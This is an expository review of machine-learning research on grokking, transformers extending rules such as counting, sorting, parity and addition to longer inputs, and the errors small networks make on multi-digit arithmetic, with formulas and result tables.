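Circuit efficiency determines which solution wins in the end, but not how long the change takes. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a formula for the delay in linear models. Some changes to the weights leave every training prediction the same, so only weight decay acts on that part of the weights. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and no momentum, each update multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.001 and λ is 1, it takes about 4,600 updates to shrink by 99%. With momentum β, the delay scales as

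(1 − β) / (ηλ)

Kim also measured the delay in modular addition and found that it followed this scaling. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a weaker dependence in 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers, also on modular arithmetic. The fitted time to generalise was

T ∝ D^−2.04 × λ^−0.64 × η^−0.50 × H^−0.27

where D is the amount of data and H the width of the network. Doubling the data makes generalization about four times faster. Doubling the weight decay cuts the time by about a third, whereas Kim's formula would halve it.

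Kataria's fit accounts for 73% of the variance and probably breaks down near the smallest workable training sets. It predicts that shrinking the training set from 30% to 29% of the table lengthens the delay before generalisation by about 7%, far less than the 40–50% that Power and colleagues measured for permutations.

### Grokking without weight decay

Kim's formula gives an infinite delay when the weight decay λ is zero, but the division network of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their own theory. They suspect that something else in gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This conjecture would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible.

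Nanda and colleagues' networks, by contrast, did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Training time may explain part of the difference. Their main run lasted 40,000 updates, and the division network had not begun to improve after that many updates either.

Other explanations do not require weight decay. In "lazy" training, a network fits the data by recombining the features it had at its random start, and its internal weights hardly change. In "rich" training, it learns new features. If the lazy fit comes first and feature learning is slow, the network will memorise and then generalise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) summarises research in which the delay between memorising and generalising depends on the scale of the network's outputs, how well its initial features suit the task, and the size of the dataset.

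Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model simple enough to solve in which a similar delay occurs. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so it reveals the label perfectly but is very small. The other inputs are random noise. The model's prediction is

u × v × (core feature) + weighted sum of the noise inputs

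With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the noise weights quickly fit nearly all the training labels using chance correlations. The network learns the core feature more slowly because the gradient on u is proportional to both v and ε, and the gradient on v to both u and ε. When all three are small, the product uv grows slowly, over a time of about 1/ε. As the core feature takes over the prediction, the noise weights shrink and test accuracy rises, even though training uses no weight decay.

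Too much weight decay can prevent grokking in this model. The core feature's final share of the prediction is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative, where q is the part of the labels that noise cannot fit, about 0.1 here. With ε = 0.01, the share is 0.9 at a weight decay of 0.0001 but zero at 0.001. The model also fails to generalise if the noise inputs outnumber the examples, because noise fits the labels completely and leaves no error for the core feature to correct.

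This proves that different learning speeds can produce the delay without any penalty on the weights. But the input contains the useful feature from the start, while a network learning modular addition has to construct its circles. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that their fast and slow phases may reflect a separation of time scales similar to that between the lazy and rich regimes, but they don't claim that the phases and regimes are the same.

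The numerical precision of softmax may explain why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. Computers commonly store a network's numbers to about seven significant digits. If the right answer's logit is 17 higher than a wrong answer's, the wrong answer's exponential is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times as large, so adding it to the total changes nothing after rounding. When this happens for every wrong answer, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1, the loss is exactly zero, and the gradient no longer raises the right logit. Training can then stall before the general circuit has formed. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue, but this doesn't explain why continued learning would favour the general circuit.

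### When has a network learned the rule?

If a general circuit forms before accuracy jumps, the network may contain the rule while still giving wrong answers. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tried to extract the rule from such networks. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and were trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. As in the ReLU networks of He, Wang and colleagues, the weights of most units formed waves, and the output wave's phase, or shift, was the sum of the two input phases. Swaroop kept only each unit's main frequency and phases, and used them to build a new network out of perfect waves.

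When the original networks first reached 99% training accuracy, they got 0.00% of the held-out pairs right, while the rebuilt versions got 85.2%. Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the training labels deliberately wrong. These never generalised and finished at 0.40%, but their rebuilt versions reached 95.8%. The same method applied to random weights gave about 1%, which is chance level, so the phases in the trained networks carried information about addition.

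But much of the rebuilt networks' accuracy comes from the rebuilding method, which makes the wave heights equal, cleans up the wave shapes and removes the biases. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, the rebuilt versions of the early networks scored only 37–63%. Swaroop also made networks from scratch with random phases, requiring only that each output phase equal the sum of the input phases, and those with 256 units scored 98.5%. A trained network therefore needs little more than this relation and a good spread of frequencies to score well once rebuilt.

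A network may still have learned a rule even if an attempt to rebuild a working network from that rule fails. With tanh units in place of ReLU, the trained networks answered 99.6% of held-out pairs correctly. The rebuilt networks answered only 0.8% correctly, because the phases followed a slightly different relation.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026) at first made a stronger claim, that a network can encode information long before it can use it. Its transformers had an encoder to read a number's digits and a decoder to write the answer. They were trained on one step of the Collatz process, which halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. In base 8, after 2,000 updates, a linear probe on the encoder could tell odd numbers from even ones with 99.7% accuracy, but the model got only 38% of answers right. The model's accuracy jumped at about 44,000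 updates. The April 2026 version concluded that the encoder had learned the necessary structure early and the decoder was slow to use it.

The October revision weakens much of that evidence. A number's last digit in base 8 shows whether the number is odd or even, so the probe works just as well on the raw digits or on an untrained encoder. Gomezjurado also froze the encoder at different points in its training and trained a new decoder on each frozen version for 1,000 updates. The decoders reached 30% accuracy with the encoder from update 2,000, 60% with the one from update 50,000 and 94% with the one from update 500,000. This test used a single seed, but it suggests that the encoder kept improving long after the probe had nothing more to detect.

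The delay also depended on the number of distinct training examples. A model trained on 1,000 integers between 1 and 10,000 had not reached 90% accuracy after 58,000 updates, while one trained on 5,000 integers got there in 4,000 updates. The number of integers a model needed varied with the number base, and carrying explains much of the variation. When a model multiplies by 3 in base 6, the digit 5 always produces a carry of 2, but in base 8 it produces 1 or 2, depending on the carry from the digits before it. With 500 training integers, models in base 6 reached at least 96% accuracy, whereas those in base 8 needed about 8,000 integers to do as well. For 5n + 1, base 10 was the easy base, as expected from the same reasoning.

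A network with 0.40% accuracy does not compute addition, no matter what a researcher can build from its phases, but part of it may already carry out the right procedure. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss is better evidence of partial learning than a rebuilt network is, because calculating it only removes parts of the original network's output. A network that has learned the whole addition table can also lose full accuracy if it then trains on too small a part of the table.

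## When do transformers extend a rule to longer inputs?

Addition modulo 113 has a finite number of possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. They can't do this for long addition, copying or sorting, whose rules apply to inputs of any length, so they usually train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones. The intended rule still works on the longer inputs, but memorized answers don't cover them, and a similar rule that depends on the training lengths will usually fail.

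A transformer can in principle extend a rule to longer inputs because most of its weights are not tied to a particular input length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer without positional information has one fixed set of weights that defines a function on sequences of any length. The same MLP processes every token, and attention averages over however many tokens there are. If the network learns the right procedure from 20-token inputs, it needs no new weights for 50 tokens.

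### Untrained positions

Attention alone is largely unaffected by token order, so most transformers add a positional encoding. One common scheme learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. If the training inputs have at most 25 tokens, the vectors for positions 26 to 50 are still untrained when the network first uses them on longer test inputs.

Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, replaced positions with random labels in ascending order, so that longer inputs would not contain positions unseen in training. The first three items might be labelled 4, 19 and 37 in one sequence and 2, 11 and 12 in another. The labels ran up to 50, and training on sequences of 5 to 25 items covered the whole range. Two-layer transformers then sorted sequences of 26 to 50 items by shape, colour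 and texture with few errors per item, although the share of completely correct sequences fell with length. With standard positional encodings they did worse, even at the training lengths.

Zhou and colleagues kept the learned position vectors but filled a long input window with several short problems and shifted it at random, so that training covered every position. Rotary encodings, which are common in language models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens, but a long input can contain distances that never occurred in training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, models with rotary encodings handled longer inputs less well than models with learned vectors.

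### Attention that spreads out

Even with familiar positions, attention can lose its focus as inputs grow. Suppose a head has to pick out one token among n competitors, and that token's score exceeds each of theirs by a margin m. Softmax gives the right token the weight

e^m / (e^m + n) = 1 / (1 + n e^−m)

If the right token's attention score exceeds the score of each of n competitors by the same margin m, the token gets more than half of the attention only if m > ln n. Getting 99% requires a margin of about ln n + 4.6. With a margin of 5, the token gets 88% of the attention among 20 competitors, 75% among 50, 50% among 150 and 13% among 1,000.

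The required margin grows slowly, rising by only ln 3, or about 1.1, when the number of competitors goes from 50 to 150. But training on short inputs does little to push the margin beyond what those inputs need. Fixed weights also limit how large it can get, so attention must become diffuse at some length. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights in their definition of a transformer, so their account of which tasks extend to longer inputs does not include this limit.

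Some tasks do not need sharp attention. To find the most frequent token, a head can attend equally to every position, and its average contains each token's share of the input. The method is the same at every length, although a lead of one token is harder to detect in a longer sequence.

### The counting program

Zhou and colleagues use RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's, to describe the procedures that suit a transformer. Some operations change each token separately, as an MLP does. Others select earlier tokens that meet a condition and combine their values, as attention does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

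RASP can express some procedures that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn, so Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Values other than positions are small whole numbers, and a program can only compare positions or move one step forwards or backwards. A program cannot halve a position, for example, because an encoding that supports this arithmetic on 20 tokens may not support it on 50.

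Counting is their simplest example. Given the prompt "2 5 >", the network should output 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. The program for choosing the next token is:

1. Find the latest start marker and read the two numbers after it as a and b.
2. Let x be the latest token. If x is ">", output a. If x equals b, output the end marker.
3. Otherwise, output x + 1.

After ">", the program outputs 2. With 2 as the latest token, the program outputs 3, and it continues this way until it reaches 5, which equals b. The program needs no loop of its own because a language model runs once for every token it writes.

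Transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100, and those trained on counts of up to 60 or more were almost perfect on counts of 150. Every number was a single token that also occurred in training, so this tested longer counts, not larger numbers.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the count so far with random numbers to test whether the networks still behaved as the program would. The networks nearly always began with *a* and then added one to the latest number, but they stopped less reliably. Networks that did poorly on longer counts often output the end marker too early, and those trained on shorter counts sometimes failed to output it after *b*.

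### The RASP-Generalization Conjecture

The conjecture applies to transformers that have learned their training distribution almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues propose that such a network is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- Realizability: a single transformer can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
- Simplicity: a RASP-L program, preferably a short one, can express this computation.
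- Diversity: the training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that would fit them but fail on other inputs.

The conjecture rests on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. RASP-L program length is a measure of simplicity designed for transformers, unlike general measures such as the degree of a polynomial. The diversity condition is meant to exclude rules that match the intended one only on the training data. For instance, if every counting sequence in training has the same length, a network could learn to stop after a fixed number of tokens. Networks trained on such data did not extend to other lengths at all.

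Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks for which they could write a short program and three for which they could not.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Almost perfect at 150 after training up to 60 |
| Most frequent token | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
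| Sorting | Yes | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying two repeating symbols | No | Fails |
| Addition | No | Chance level with five or more extra tokens |
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | No | Chance level with five or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks show that how simple a rule sounds to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer. If no token repeats, the network can use an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the token just written and outputs whatever came after it. In copying "a c d b", the network writes c, finds c in the prompt and continues with d. This fails for "a b a a b" because a appears three times. The network would have to work out which position it has reached, which requires the position arithmetic that RASP-L excludes.

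Parity fails for another reason. A person can go through the digits while remembering whether the count of ones so far is odd or even, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot take one step per digit before it answers. It could instead add up all the ones and test whether the total is even, but on longer inputs this requires handling totals larger than any in training.

### Reformatting addition and parity

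The conjecture also predicts that changing the format will help if it makes the program shorter. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7". With these index hints, the network can find matching digits through the kind of look-up that an induction head performs. The researchers also reversed the answer to "b1a9", with the ones digit first, so that each carry depends on digits the network has already processed.

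With index hints, networks extended addition to longer random sums, whether they wrote the answer's digits in the usual order or in reverse. But random sums rarely contain long chains of carries. On sums with the longest possible chain, such as 381 + 619, networks that wrote the answer in the usual order did not extend to longer inputs at all. When networks wrote the answer in reverse, most runs trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly.

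With index hints, addition in the usual digit order also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common. Networks trained on this data also succeeded on the hardest sums in the usual order, as the diversity condition predicts.

For parity, the network used a scratchpad, where it wrote intermediate steps before its answer. Given "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", the network writes "+ c − d +". It begins with + for even, then copies the hint letter before each 1 and switches the sign. The last sign is the answer. Each step needs only the previous sign and the next 1, so the network no longer has to process the whole sequence in one pass. Networks trained on sequences of up to 40 digits had perfect accuracy on 50-digit sequences in every run.

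Scratchpads do not always help. When the network wrote the sum of the digits modulo 10 before giving the parity, no run generalized significantly to longer inputs. When the task was to find the most frequent token, a scratchpad lowered the accuracy of both the written steps and the final answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the steps, which required a longer program than the original task.

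### What C-RASP proves

The original conjecture is hard to test strictly because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. In practice a task counted as hard if Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program for it, and they concede that some of RASP-L's restrictions may seem contrived. A related language, C-RASP, is precise enough for proofs. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. To check that ones are at least as common as zeros, for example, a program tests whether

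(number of ones) − (number of zeros) ≥ 0

The main theorem comes from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Xinting Huang and others, 2025). *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a result about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner chooses among transformers with limited numerical precision that are correct on every input up to that length, favouring simple ones. Any position-dependent interactions in these transformers must be determined only by the distance between tokens and disappear beyond some distance.

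If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the network that the idealised learner chooses is also correct on the longer test inputs, provided the training inputs are long enough. The basic theorem covers transformers without positional encodings, and a version of C-RASP with some operations on positions covers those with absolute encodings. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length exists, but a given experiment may not have reached it, and gradient descent may not find the same network as the idealised learner. According to Kraus and colleagues, the theorem has been a good practical guide, and transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks outside C-RASP.

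Kraus and colleagues used the theory to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, but they proved that the guarantee for longer inputs covers far less if the set of symbols is fixed. Any yes-or-no problem the guarantee covers belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

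The difficulty comes from two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues replaced both with operations available in C*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP that allows an unlimited set of symbols. They gave each storage location its own signpost token, so the number of symbols grows with the problem. They also recorded changes instead of values. If a location starts at 0 and the record shows three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, it now holds 1. The network can work this out by counting, without identifying the latest entry. They proved that, with these two techniques, a similar idealised learner can extend the simulation of any Turing machine, a standard model of a general-purpose computer, to longer inputs. Their signposts generalise index hints, so the proof also helps explain why hints work.

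### Recovering programs from trained networks

A network that extends a rule to longer inputs may not contain a short program for it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked directly for such programs in small transformers that they trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150.

Their method first translates a network into an equivalent program in D-RASP, a version of RASP with the softmax attention that real transformers use. The program has separate lines for the different paths that information can take through the layers, so it can be very long. One four-layer network for finding the most frequent token became 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed the parts that made almost no difference to the output and, where possible, replaced tables of learned numbers with simple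 operations such as "select the tokens equal to this one". This reduced the program to three lines. A one-layer network for the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

The researchers counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's answers at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. They tested 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. For the languages, the network had to list the symbols that could come next.

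| | Extended to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not extend | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Several programs matched what researchers had expected. The program for copying without repeats was an induction head, and the program for sorting selected the next larger number. The counting network looked up each number's successor in a stored table instead of adding 1.

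The program for brackets nested up to four deep was less obvious. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the sequence so far. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of one token at any length. The program allows another opening bracket only while the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the start marker's share.

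The three failed algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying with repeats. The parity and addition failures are weak evidence about the effect of length, because those networks reached only 93.9% and 50.0% accuracy at the training lengths. Two networks trained on the same counting task make a better comparison. Both scored 100% at the training lengths, but on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens one scored 99.3% and the other zero, and only the network that scored 99.3% yielded a program.

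Huang and colleagues also studied six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. They were able to decompile three of the six into programs when the programs had to match the networks only at the training lengths. Those three networks followed an orderly procedure that worked on short inputs but failed on longer ones. The researchers could not decompile the other three, even where the networks' answers were right.

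The method assumes that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector according to the spread of its values. This assumption failed for five formal languages on which the networks scored 100% up to length 150. One was brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and 12, so the missing program for depth three more likely reflects a limit of the method than a different kind of rule.

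The method also applies only to transformers of the GPT-2 design with absolute positional encodings, and Huang and colleagues have not applied it to a large language model. A program with a 90% match could still miss rare cases. For the main results, they tried many settings and selected the network that best extended the rule to longer inputs on each task. When they trained ten networks per task with different seeds, the link between extending the rule and decompiling into a program was weaker. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten networks extended the rule but only seven yielded programs. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, two networks yielded programs although none extended the rule.

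### Loops and brackets

A looped or universal transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a very small one for expressions with brackets. Each pass evaluates the deepest brackets, and the network stops when no brackets remain. For example, in arithmetic modulo 10, it evaluates ((2 + 3) × 4) by replacing (2 + 3) with 5, then (5 × 4) with 0.

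One network uses a positional encoding that finds the deepest brackets by keeping a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The researchers trained the network on expressions of depth one and two and tested it at depths from three to 30, where the longest expression had more than 41,000 tokens. It scored 100% on modular arithmetic, Boolean logic and ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of digits. The Boolean version had only 280 learnable parameters. All ten seeds converged for arithmetic, as did nine out of ten for each of the other tasks.

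Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers with three different positional encodings on the same problems. At depth three, these models scored between 10% and 23% on arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%, even though the researchers specified the number of passes. Looping alone was therefore not enough. The special design requires complete brackets, and Ito and colleagues say it does not directly support long addition with carries.

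### Transfer from longer tasks

A network can also extend a task to longer inputs if it trains on longer examples of a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. Networks trained only on this task did not learn to add longer numbers. Others also trained on two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur. Some of these networks could add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, although they had never seen a complete sum that long.

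Addition did not improve when the longer task was only to copy the first number, so longer inputs alone did not produce this effect. Cai and colleagues also measured how much each task depended on each attention head by replacing the head's output with its average. In most cases, the better the transfer, the more the two tasks relied on the same heads. Rotary encodings gave better transfer than no positional encoding, so the best choice of encoding depends on the experiment.

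Training on ordinary text and code had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained each one on short sums. Later versions could then handle longer sums than earlier ones, though the model could barely do the task before it was trained on short sums.

But accuracy in the addition experiment remained low above 32 digits. The networks had extended addition only to the length of the related tasks and had not learned a procedure that works for every length.

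### Variation between seeds

For each set of tasks, Cai and colleagues trained five networks on the same data, varying only the initial weights, yet some networks extended the rule to longer inputs and others did not. Within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell sharply during training, while accuracy on shorter sums stayed high. Yongchao Zhou and others reached a similar conclusion in their 2024 paper, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*.

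Whether a transformer learns to count on longer inputs can depend on the rest of the set-up as well as the task. Counting was one of the clearest successes for Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, who reported medians over 20 seeds. When Huang and colleagues compared seeds, only one counting network in ten extended the rule to longer inputs. They used networks with fewer layers and stopped training as soon as the networks were perfect at the training lengths, which may explain part of the difference. A short program for a task therefore makes success more likely, but a particular run may still fail to find it.

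### Did the network find the rule?

The aids described here differ in how much of the rule they supply. Random position labels contain no information about how to sort, so a network that uses them to sort 50 items has learned the sorting from examples. Index hints show which digits to add together, but the network still has to learn to add them and handle the carry. In the parity scratchpad, the designer chose the whole procedure and trained the network on every intermediate result. The network learned to carry out one step reliably and repeat it.

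Ito and colleagues' network, which achieved perfect scores, had to learn that brackets were the tokens to count, which tokens to combine and what each operator did. The same design learned three kinds of expression, so the answers were not built in. But the designers did build in the repeated evaluation of the deepest brackets, which extends the solution from depth two to depth 30. The standard looped transformers did not have this procedure built in and failed to learn it.

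Zhou and colleagues' addition networks gave correct answers on sums longer than those in training, but the function they learned takes numbers with index hints, which another program has to insert. Without the hints, the networks did no better than chance on sums that were only slightly longer. The correct answers are therefore limited evidence of what training can discover unaided.

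## What goes wrong when a network trained on short sums meets longer ones?

A low score on longer sums says little about its cause, because a network that misplaces every digit and one that gets a single digit wrong both fail on exact match. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated the errors in a tiny transformer whose training data already contained every digit rule it needed. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.)

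### The same sums in a new layout

The network had one layer and represented each token with only 16 numbers. It trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. Column addition needs 200 rules, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. For example, 8 + 7 with an incoming carry gives 6 and carries 1. All 200 rules occur in the two-digit sums, so a network that learned them in general form could apply them to a third column.

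Shintani trained networks on two-digit sums, and exact match averaged 92.0% over five seeds. When Shintani then padded the same sums to three digits, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, exact match fell to 0.08%. The padding moves the plus sign and pushes three of the four answer digits past the ninth character, where every training string had ended. Position schemes designed for arithmetic improved the prediction of individual characters but left exact match near zero. Only training on both layouts made much difference, raising exact match on the padded sums to 44.3%.

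### The carry flag

Networks trained on both layouts still failed on genuine three-digit sums. Shintani's explanation is that they wrote the answer's hundreds digit as 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 if it didn't. The intended rule adds the two hundreds digits and the carry, but the training numbers were all below 100, so their hundreds digits were 0 and both rules gave the same answer.

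The table shows what the carry-flag rule predicts, assuming the network gets the tens and units right and always writes 0 in the thousands place, as it did in training.

| Sum | Carry from the tens | Carry-flag answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 049 + 073 | 1 | 0122 | 0122 |
| 241 + 320 | 0 | 0061 | 0561 |
| 289 + 173 | 1 | 0162 | 0462 |
| 782 + 289 | 1 | 0171 | 1071 |

In 289 + 173, the units add up to 12, so the tens add up to 8 + 7 + 1 = 16 and carry 1. The intended rule then gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the hundreds digit, while the flag rule gives 1.

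The logits support this account. At the hundreds place, the flag digit's logit exceeded the correct digit's by an average of 99 to 288, depending on the type of sum. After training on extra examples that targeted this error, the correct digit led by 30 to 110. The flag digit stayed ahead after training on the same amount of extra data without those examples, so the additional training alone does not explain the change.

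### Errors in the lower digits

Correcting the hundreds digit produced few fully correct answers. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the targeted examples raised the share of answers with the right first two digits from almost zero to 68.9%, but only 4.8% of those answers also had both remaining digits right.

Shintani next took networks whose carry error had been largely repaired and gave them equal amounts of different extra data. This table shows their exact-match scores on three kinds of three-digit sum.

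| Extra data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits, given the right upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

Practice on the lower digits helped most when the examples paired them with the correct upper digits. Shintani concludes that the networks could often produce each half of the answer but failed to join the right halves.

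A larger network, with two layers and 32 numbers per token, reached 72% to 75% with the last kind of data. In 95% to 97% of its wrong answers whose first two digits were right, only the tens digit was wrong. That digit tended to be too low when no carry went into the hundreds and too high when one did. Training on examples aimed at this pattern raised exact match on the hardest sums, those with a carry into the thousands, from 66.4% to 82.2%.

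These stages follow the order in which Shintani addressed the errors, and a network left to train on two-digit sums would not necessarily pass through them. The smallest networks also struggled with their own training data. Their 44.3% accuracy on padded sums, for instance, was on strings they had seen in training. Some of the later errors may therefore come from limited capacity. The carry flag is harder to explain that way, because nothing in the training data favours the intended rule over it, whatever the size of the network. Shintani inferred the flag from outputs, logits and attention weights, without tracing a full circuit.

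### Why a random test set misses this

Researchers usually test a network by holding out a random part of the data, say 20% of the two-digit sums. To show how little this tests, Shintani used a simple program that stores the digit rules it finds in the training sums and applies them column by column. The program scored 100% on the random split.

The training set almost certainly contains every rule for the tens column. Each rule appears in at least 45 of the 10,000 sums, and the chance that all 45 land in the held-out fifth is about 0.2⁴⁵, or less than one in 10³¹. More importantly for the score, the held-out sums also use numbers below 100, and the carry-flag rule answers all such sums correctly, so testing on a random split of this data cannot distinguish that rule from addition.

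Shintani also held out whole categories of sums. When the training sums contained no sustained chains of carries, the same program scored zero on sums with such chains. The held-out sums have to be chosen to test for a particular way the network might be wrong.

### Carries in addition circuits

Networks large enough to learn their training task can still follow an incomplete carry rule. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. The network writes the answer from left to right, so it must work out the carries in advance.

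Quirke and Barez found that it computes each answer digit separately. For the thousands digit:

1. One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
2. Another checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry or sums to exactly 9.
3. The last checks whether the tens column produces a carry, which matters only if the hundreds column sums to 9 and so passes the carry on.

The MLP then combines the results, which have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. That is few enough for it to store an answer for each, although Quirke and Barez did not test whether it does. Ablation supports the view that the heads do different jobs. On sums without carries, neutralising the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while neutralising either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

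The procedure uses three columns, but some carries travel further. In 445 + 555, a carry from the units reaches the thousands digit. The heads that compute the thousands digit never attend to the units, and the network does badly on such sums. With random digits, the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units in only about one sum in 220.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), repaired this failure. Adding more examples with long carry chains did not lower the final loss of a one-layer network, but adding a second layer did. The networks with two or three layers sort columns into three classes: those that carry, those that don't, and those that sum to 9, where the carry is uncertain. They resolve the uncertain columns by using the columns further right. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds each sum to 9, and the carry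 from the units makes both of them carry.

Of the 46 networks in the study, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test problems, and all 27 of these that could add shared the same basic circuit. In one five-digit network, keeping 48 selected components out of 152 preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none of it. Each network was trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so the results are evidence that transformers can learn the whole carry rule at a fixed length, but they don't show whether the networks can apply it to longer numbers.

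A single layer can represent the rule for addition, although a second layer helps the network learn it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, reports a one-layer transformer with five parameters that got all 10,010 of the ten-digit additions it was given right. One parameter is the angle between neighbouring digits on a circle and another is the threshold for carrying, so the design supplies much of the rule.

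### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

Networks also learn digits in a different order from the one in which people compute them. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer in reverse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the data. The leading digit of one input gives some information about the leading digit of the sum, but no single input digit gives any about the lower digits. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks also failed to learn the lower digits.

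On products of a long number and a single digit, the networks learned from both ends towards the middle. When both numbers are long, the middle may never be learned at all. The formula for each digit explains why. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let r be the carry. The total for column k is

t_k = (sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k) + r_(k−1)

The answer digit is the remainder when t_k is divided by 10, and the new carry r_k is the quotient. For 47 × 86:

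- Units: 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
- Tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, so write 4 and carry 8.
- Hundreds: 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so write 0 and carry 4.

In multiplication, carries can be much larger than in addition, and each one depends on every column to its right. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit of the result from the right depends on ten of the 16 digit products, and the fifth depends on 13. The leading digit formally depends on all 16, but the product of the two numbers' leading digits usually comes close to determining it.

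Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With what they call standard fine-tuning, in which the network sees only problems and answers, it got only about 1% of answers entirely right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third from the right, and never the other four. A 12-layer network did no better. They also cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so larger models do not always fail at this length.

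The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy with implicit chain-of-thought training. At first, each training example included written steps with partial products and running sums. On each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and answer remained. The network gradually had to do the steps internally.

In the successful network, first-layer heads each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the sequence. Second-layer heads then retrieved the products needed for each answer digit. A linear probe estimated the column totals t_k much more accurately in this network than in the one that failed.

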